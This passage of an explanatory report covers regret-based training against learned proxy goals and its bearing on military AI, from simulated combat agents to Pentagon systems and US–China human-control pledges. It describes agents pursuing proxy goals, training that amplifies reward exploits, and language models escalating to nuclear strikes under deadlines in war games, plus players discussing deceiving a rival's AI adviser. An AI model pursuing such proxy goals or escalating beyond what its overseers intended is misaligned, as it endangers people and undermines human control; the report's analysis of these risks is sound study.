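This is Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Unlike their theorem on ordinary training, it doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing levels in the original mix. In the earlier example, ordinary training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum could produce the proxy policy, because distinguishing levels made up only 1 per cent of the mix. Minimax regret training with the same tolerance rules that policy out, because the adversary can train it entirely on distinguishing levels, where it loses 0.9.

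Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that approximate minimax regret training would accept any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every possible mix. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is close to the maximum but below it, the guarantee weakens by the difference.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. For example, if apples are on the left in one level and on the right in another, and the agent can't tell which level it is in, no policy has zero regret in both. Some regret is therefore unavoidable, and the agent may have no incentive to improve in easier levels once its regret there is below that amount.

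Training on the levels where the agent earns the least can select mostly impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80 per cent of the levels that the adversary collected were impossible for most training mixes, because walls completely blocked the way to the cheese. An adversary that selects levels by regret would not favour these levels, because no policy could do better on them and their regret is therefore zero.

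### How the adversary finds levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods, both of which keep a store of 4,096 levels. Prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between two steps. In one, it draws new levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret in them, and stores those with the highest regret. In the other, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates.

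ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of its training levels, for example by moving walls or the mouse's starting position, and keeps the copies with high regret. One level with the cheese away from the corner can therefore produce many more like it. In the main experiments, these changes couldn't turn a usual level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL had to find at least one distinguishing level in the original mix.

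When 1 per cent of the original levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, both methods prevented the wrong goal, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it exact regret, calculated from the highest return possible in each level. It then worked in all three maze games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent. When the researchers let its alterations create distinguishing levels, it worked even if the original mix contained none. The methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training because they also try out levels they don't train on.

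Designers can rarely calculate regret exactly, so the researchers also tested an estimate, which is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its current average return there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests.

Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the agent spends its time collecting keys and has never opened more than one chest there. If it still opens one on average, its estimated regret is zero, even though it could open two more. The adversary then drops the level that the agent most needs. In the real game, chests were rare in distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance. ACCEL probably did worse than PLR because it also filled its store with copies of badly chosen levels.

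The estimate is therefore least reliable when the agent has a firm proxy goal, since such an agent rarely discovers how much it is missing. A forager that always attacks would have the same problem, because it never finds out what it would earn by not attacking.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, find that existing estimates of regret fail to identify difficult levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their new estimate does better, but they designed it to improve performance in new levels generally, so its effect on proxy goals still needs testing.

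*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it could miss a proxy goal that the agent pursues consistently. An agent that always runs to the corner would fail every level with the cheese elsewhere, so those levels would look too hard and be left out of training.

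### Two conditions for the remedy

The designer must be able to generate situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. This is easy in a maze where a program can put the cheese anywhere, but harder when nobody has thought of the relevant situation or knows how to simulate it. Mild versions of these situations may sometimes be enough. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese to a small area around the corner. In some cases, agents trained on high-regret levels still learned to find it anywhere in the maze, while ordinary training failed whatever the size of the area.

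The reward must also be correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in rare cases, which are the ones their methods select. If a faulty reward gives points for an exploit, an agent that ignores the exploit has high regret under that reward. The adversary will then choose more levels where the exploit works, and training will teach the agent to use it.

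A reward function can also be correct for one agent but omit harm to others. Without the penalty for attacking, a forager that attacks at a supply of 1.7 apples per step has a regret of only half an apple, while its rival loses 20.5. An adversary looking for high regret would not select this orchard. If the rival's loss matters to the designer, the reward function has to include it.

### Several learning agents

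The results on proxy goals all come from agents that learn alone. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) extends regret-based training to games with other players. Its method, MAESTRO, chooses the environment and the other players together, because an opponent might cause trouble only on certain maps. MAESTRO measures regret against the best policy for that environment and those players. The work proves that if MAESTRO reaches an equilibrium, the agent has a minimax regret policy.

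In the stag hunt, such a policy might work as follows. Suppose a hunter must choose a probability of hunting the stag without knowing what its partner will do. With the original payoffs, hunting a different animal from the partner loses one point compared with hunting the same one, so the worst-case regret is lowest if the hunter hunts the stag half the time. If the payoff for hunting a hare alone rises from 3 to 3.5, hunting a hare while the partner hunts the stag loses only half a point, and the best probability falls to one third.

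The minimax regret policy changes gradually with the payoff, whereas the best response to a partner who hunts the stag 60 per cent of the time switches completely from stag to hare. Entropy regularization also smooths such jumps, but the minimax regret policy guards against an unknown partner. When both hunters are this cautious, it lowers their scores. In the original game, two hunters who each go for the stag half the time get 2 points on average, compared with 4 if they always hunted it together.

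Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the group. Two hunters who always hunt hares have zero regret against each other because they are in equilibrium, yet each gets only 1 point. If all the training partners hunt hares, the adversary will find nothing to correct. The training pool needs partners who reliably hunt the stag, just as a forager that has met only attackers needs to train with some peaceful rivals.

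## What this means for military use

Researchers have trained agents to command units in simulated battles, and armed forces now use language models to help prepare real operations. A commander who relies on either kind of system needs to know whether it will act in a crisis as it did in an exercise.

### What armed forces use

Officers use war games to train staff and try out plans, and a program that plays one side well lets them run many more games. Scotty Black, a US Marine Corps officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote in 2024 that the Department of Defense was interested in scaling AI up to large, complex war-game scenarios.

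Language models are closer to operational use. In August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Gemini, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, have also agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

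In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that analyse operational data and recommend courses of action. Its first uses include predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The agents are meant to give commanders options within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported that officials had set deadlines for working out the details, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

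### Trained agents in simulated battles

The clearest numbers come from *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis. Their agents commanded two units against a single enemy unit that never moved. Destroying the enemy earned 100 points, and each turn that ended with a unit in a nearby city earned a bonus. Cannon and Goericke trained five agents with a bonus of 0 points, five with 20 and five with 60.

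With no bonus, all five agents destroyed the enemy and stayed where they were. With a bonus of 60, all five bypassed the enemy and went straight to the city. With a bonus of 20, three agents attacked first and then occupied the city, earning about 240 points on average. The other two went straight to the city and earned only 180.

A force that goes straight to the city can hold it for ten of the game's 20 turns. One that attacks first holds it for six or eight turns, depending on which unit the enemy shoots at. If both cases are equally likely, the two plans earn the same when

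$$10b = 100 + 7b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx 33,$$

where $b$ is the bonus per turn. The best plan therefore switches from fighting to bypassing the enemy at a bonus of about 33, between two of the values tested. The experiment doesn't show whether trained agents would switch abruptly there.

Cannon and Goericke also describe an earlier experiment by Boron, in which three units faced two. With a discount factor above 0.98, all three units attacked the stronger enemy together before moving on to the weaker one. With a lower discount factor, they split up to attack both at once and finish sooner.

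Rewards can also affect how an agent fights in the air. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes two agents built for simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One agent earned more reward for shots at close range, and it took damaging shots that could expose it to a counter-manoeuvre. The other earned the same reward at any distance and concentrated on keeping an attacking position.

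In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) describe a single policy trained to command a simulated battalion for a project by Airbus and the German armed forces. The policy received its objective in words, and its reward depended on that objective. It moved its companies differently when told to attack as quickly as possible than when told to keep its own losses low. The researchers show this with maps of one example, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also warn that agents may neglect casualties and the mission itself if they are rewarded only for destroying enemies.

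An added reward can change agents' behaviour even when it shouldn't change which policies are best. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, agents trained by self-play mostly gathered an army and attacked. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents became more careful when they also received potential-based shaping, an added reward based on their advantage in land, armies and castles. These agents won 71.9 per cent of games against agents trained without it. The shaping probably changed only what the agents learned.

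### New scenarios

Fewer experiments vary the scenario. In one, Cannon and Goericke trained five agents on five maps that differed only in where the city was. All five played perfectly in 100 tests on each of the first four maps. On the fifth, four occupied the city without first destroying the enemy, and only one found the better plan.

Wildfire response is a useful comparison because it also involves coordinating many vehicles and crews under pressure. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) compares agents trained on an easy fire scenario, a hard one, or several, using 1,000 simulations of each scenario. Agents trained on the hard scenario still outperformed simple rules and random tactics in easier ones. Agents trained on the easy scenario did no better than simple rules or random tactics in harder ones, probably because almost any tactic had worked in training. Agents trained on several scenarios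 had the best average result in every scenario, including one that no agent had trained on.

Some trained agents cope well with larger battles. *Bidirectional Task-Motion Planning Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Confrontation* (2025) reports that agents trained on one small scenario could command between 10 and 20 units without retraining. They won less often as the battles grew, but in the largest battle they did about as well as a conventional planning method that the researchers ran from scratch for it.

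### Rewarding caution in a war game

*MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project by Wang and Soatto, changed only the reward and kept the game fixed. The game is a simplified version of Hedgemony, which the research organisation RAND designed to help defence planners divide limited resources under uncertainty. An attacker and a defender choose their moves simultaneously for 20 turns. The agents first trained for 150 million steps against an opponent that followed fixed rules, then trained against stored versions of each other.

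When the reward followed the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, attackers gained about 140 points per 100 million training steps and defenders about 77. Wang and Soatto suggest that defence is harder to learn because a defender has to prepare for several possible attacks.

Wang and Soatto then trained agents with a heavier penalty for bad outcomes, or with a penalty for taking actions. These agents became passive, and many games ran out of time. Sometimes both sides learned to protect their scores instead of competing. The researchers think the new rewards counted caution twice, because the game already rewards it.

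Wang and Soatto had hoped to compare the strategies that each reward produced, but only for agents whose later versions reliably beat earlier ones. The cautious agents never passed this test, so their passivity may have been a sensible response to the new reward or a failure to learn the game. A failure to learn is plausible because an earlier version of the training method had collapsed partway through. Wang and Soatto don't give the size of the penalties, so we can't tell whether a small one would have had the same effect.

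The evidence from military simulations is limited. None of these experiments changes one feature of a scenario in small steps to find where behaviour shifts, and none tests whether an agent has learned a proxy goal. Most compare only two or three rewards.

### Payne on machines and strategy

Kenneth Payne, who ran the 2026 nuclear crisis games, had argued years earlier that machines would not cooperate or fight for human reasons. In his 2017 article for Defence in Depth, a response to DeepMind's Gathering experiment, he traces human cooperation to war between groups. He cites Lanchester's square law, which describes fights where everyone on one side can attack anyone on the other. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers left on each side and all fighters are equally effective, then

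$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -kB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -kA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^2 - B^2 \text{ stays constant.}$$

If five fighters meet three, this constant is $25 - 9 = 16$, so four of the five are left when the last of the three falls. Payne argues that this numerical advantage favoured people who cooperated within their group, and led to empathy and shared identities. DeepMind's agents had no such history. Payne expects groups of machines to face scarcity and conflict too, but their inclination to cooperate may be very different from ours.

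In his 2018 *Survival* article, *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?*, Payne also expects the reward function to be more ambiguous at the strategic level than in tactical tasks, because leaders often discover what they want, and how badly, only once the fighting has started. A machine could act on what they wanted at first, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later, and might choose different targets in each case. For Payne, the main danger is that a machine may solve a problem differently from how the people who set it would have if they had its speed and information.

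In Cannon and Goericke's experiment, someone had to decide how many points a city was worth compared with an enemy unit, and that decision determined whether the agents fought. A government would find it much harder to put a number on its credibility or on an ally's survival.

Later evidence has weakened other parts of the argument. Payne wrote in 2018 that modern AI faithfully tries to maximize its reward, but the CoinRun agents later learned a different goal even though their reward was correct. He also expected AI to lack the human tendency to gamble more when losing. In his own 2026 games, however, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike when it faced defeat. Language models learn from human writing, so their reasons for fighting may be more like ours than the Gathering agents' reasons were.

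### When the crisis differs from the war game

A war game that leaves out one feature of a real crisis can produce an agent with a proxy goal. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) describes combat agents that train repeatedly on the same ten randomly generated scenarios. Their reward balances defeating the enemy and occupying cities against preserving their own force. If a situation occurs in one scenario out of 20, about 60 per cent of these ten-scenario sets will not contain it, and agents trained on those sets would get no reward signal about how to act in that situation.

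The maze experiments strongly support this mechanism, but the combat studies show only lost skill and missed plans. For language models, the closest evidence is the escalation under deadlines in Payne's 2026 games. A staff that tests a model only in open-ended exercises could miss this behaviour. An exercise with a fixed last turn could instead make the model look more aggressive than it would be in a crisis with no known end.

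### A rival who changes the conditions

Accidental differences between exercises and a crisis may be harmless, but a rival will look for harmful ones. The best evidence is the search for KataGo's weaknesses, which relied on a frozen copy of the program. A military rival would rarely have a copy of the agent it faces, though it might learn something by probing the agent or watching it in exercises.

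A rival can also exploit an agent that plans perfectly. Suppose the enemy unit in Cannon and Goericke's game could retreat. With a bonus of 20 points for each turn in the city, attacking first earns about 240 points on average, and going straight to the city earns up to 200. If retreating delays the fight by two turns, the attackers lose 40 points of bonus and the two plans earn about the same. If the delay is longer, the agent should go straight to the city. A rival that understood the agent's reward could therefore save its unit without changing that reward.

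### Two automated systems that respond to each other

Two automated systems can drive each other to extremes even if neither side intends to change the other's behaviour. Payne's 2018 article compares this danger to the sharp market swings that automatic trading programs have caused.

Suppose one system answers every attack with 1.2 times the force it received, and the other with 0.8 times. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.96, so after 50 exchanges it has fallen to 13 per cent of its original level. If the second system responds with 0.85 times the force, each exchange multiplies it by 1.02, and after 50 exchanges it has grown to 2.7 times the original. In both cases, someone who tested the second system alone would see it always use less force than it received.

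Neither system in this example learns or changes its aim. The stag hunt shows that if both systems do learn, small differences in their starting points can lead them to different equilibria. MiniHedgemony suggests that both can become passive instead of escalating. These results imply that runaway escalation is possible in principle, but they don't show how likely it is between real military systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

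### Trust based on past restraint

A commander can be mistaken in trusting an agent just because it has held back in every exercise so far. GPT-5.2 held back in most of Payne's open-ended games but not under deadlines. An agent's behavior can change like this without any change in its aim, or because it has a proxy goal that the exercises never revealed.

A long record of restraint is evidence only about similar situations. Suppose an agent never attacks first in 100 independent exercises. An agent that attacks first in 3 per cent of exercises would manage this about one time in 20, so the commander can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent. But that rate applies only to exercises of the same kind, and 1,000 more exercises without a deadline would be of little use in predicting what the agent does under one. Cannon and Goericke's agents had perfect records on four maps,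 and no one could have predicted from these records that most of them would choose a worse plan on the fifth.

### Human approval, narrow tasks and testing

The simplest safeguard is to require a person to approve an agent's recommendation before it takes effect. This can stop a harmful action even if nobody knows why the agent recommended it. But the person needs enough time and information to disagree, and systems like Agent Network are meant to speed decisions up. Liao warns that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. And a commander who sees only the options an agent has selected can't choose one it left out.

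Developers can limit the damage further by giving agents narrow tasks. A reward for intercepting a missile is easier to write than one for managing a crisis, and an agent that controls only interceptors can't order an attack on a city. Narrow tasks can still have strategic consequences. Payne's 2018 article gives the example of underwater robots that track submarines. If they made nuclear-armed submarines easier to find, they could weaken a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

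Testing can reveal some problems before an agent enters service. Tadross and Jonker (2026), writing for the contractor Scale AI in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, say its planning agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test possible courses of action. Whether this helps depends on what varies between simulations. Thousands of runs with the same deadline and type of opponent would miss a change in the agent's behavior that a few dozen runs with different deadlines and opponents could find. The wildfire study suggests that training on varied scenarios also helps, at least when the problem is a loss of skill.

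Sometimes an agent should change its behaviour when circumstances change. In Cannon and Goericke's game, the best agents chose their plan based on which of their units the enemy shot first. If the enemy first shot the unit nearer the city, that unit left to occupy the city while the other finished the fight. If the enemy first shot the other unit, both stayed, because the damaged unit would have died fighting alone. An agent that always followed one plan would have scored lower. Testers therefore need to decide in advance which changes in circumstances should affect an agent's decisions and which, such as the language of a prompt, should not.

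### How people responded to a rival's AI

People also change course when a scenario changes slightly. In 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players led one nuclear power against another over a small allied state (CSIS, *Algorithmic Stability*). The researchers scripted the rival to escalate in every round. They gave two groups the same information except for one intelligence estimate, which either described the rival's AI capabilities or left them unknown.

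In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in the types of response they chose or in the average strength of those responses. In both groups, more than 60 per cent of players combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS concludes that the level of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy.

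The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the groups differed in what they knew about the rival's AI, not in how capable it was. A sample of 29 players could also easily miss a moderate effect. The groups' choices did differ in some details. Players who knew the rival's capabilities chose the mildest responses ten times, and the other group chose them four times. Mid-level responses made up 36 per cent of their choices and 60 per cent of the other group's.

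The groups differed significantly in the third round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional attacks. Players who didn't know about the rival's AI capabilities chose a more aggressive conventional response, though both groups stayed below the nuclear threshold. Some players who did know about them discussed deceiving the AI that advised the rival's leaders. A military agent would have to withstand this kind of deliberate interference.

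These games show that keeping a person in charge doesn't remove sensitivity to context. They don't show whether people are more or less sensitive than machines, because no AI agent took part. People can at least explain their reasons to colleagues and superiors during a crisis. Commanders also usually think differently from one another, while copies of one model could all make the same mistake at once.

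### Rules and the understanding of November 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges the need for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

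In June 2026, a separate policy on autonomy in weapons required reviews to ensure that commanders and operators could exercise judgment over the use of force. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. Both details come from Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a longer Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The 2023 version of the policy, Directive 3000.09, also calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.

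Such tests could reveal some of the weaknesses a rival might exploit. But the policy applies to weapons, and a language model that only recommends an attack may not count as one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said this in a statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

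Presidents Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, saying Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

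TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. Two automated systems could exchange many small attacks without either side launching a "major" operation. A person who monitors actions that AI initiates, as in the new US targeting doctrine, might also count as involved.

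The public accounts don't mention testing or the advice leaders receive from AI. The language models that favoured a nuclear launch in Touchent's experiment were only advisers. A leader who followed their advice would have met the condition Bessent described.
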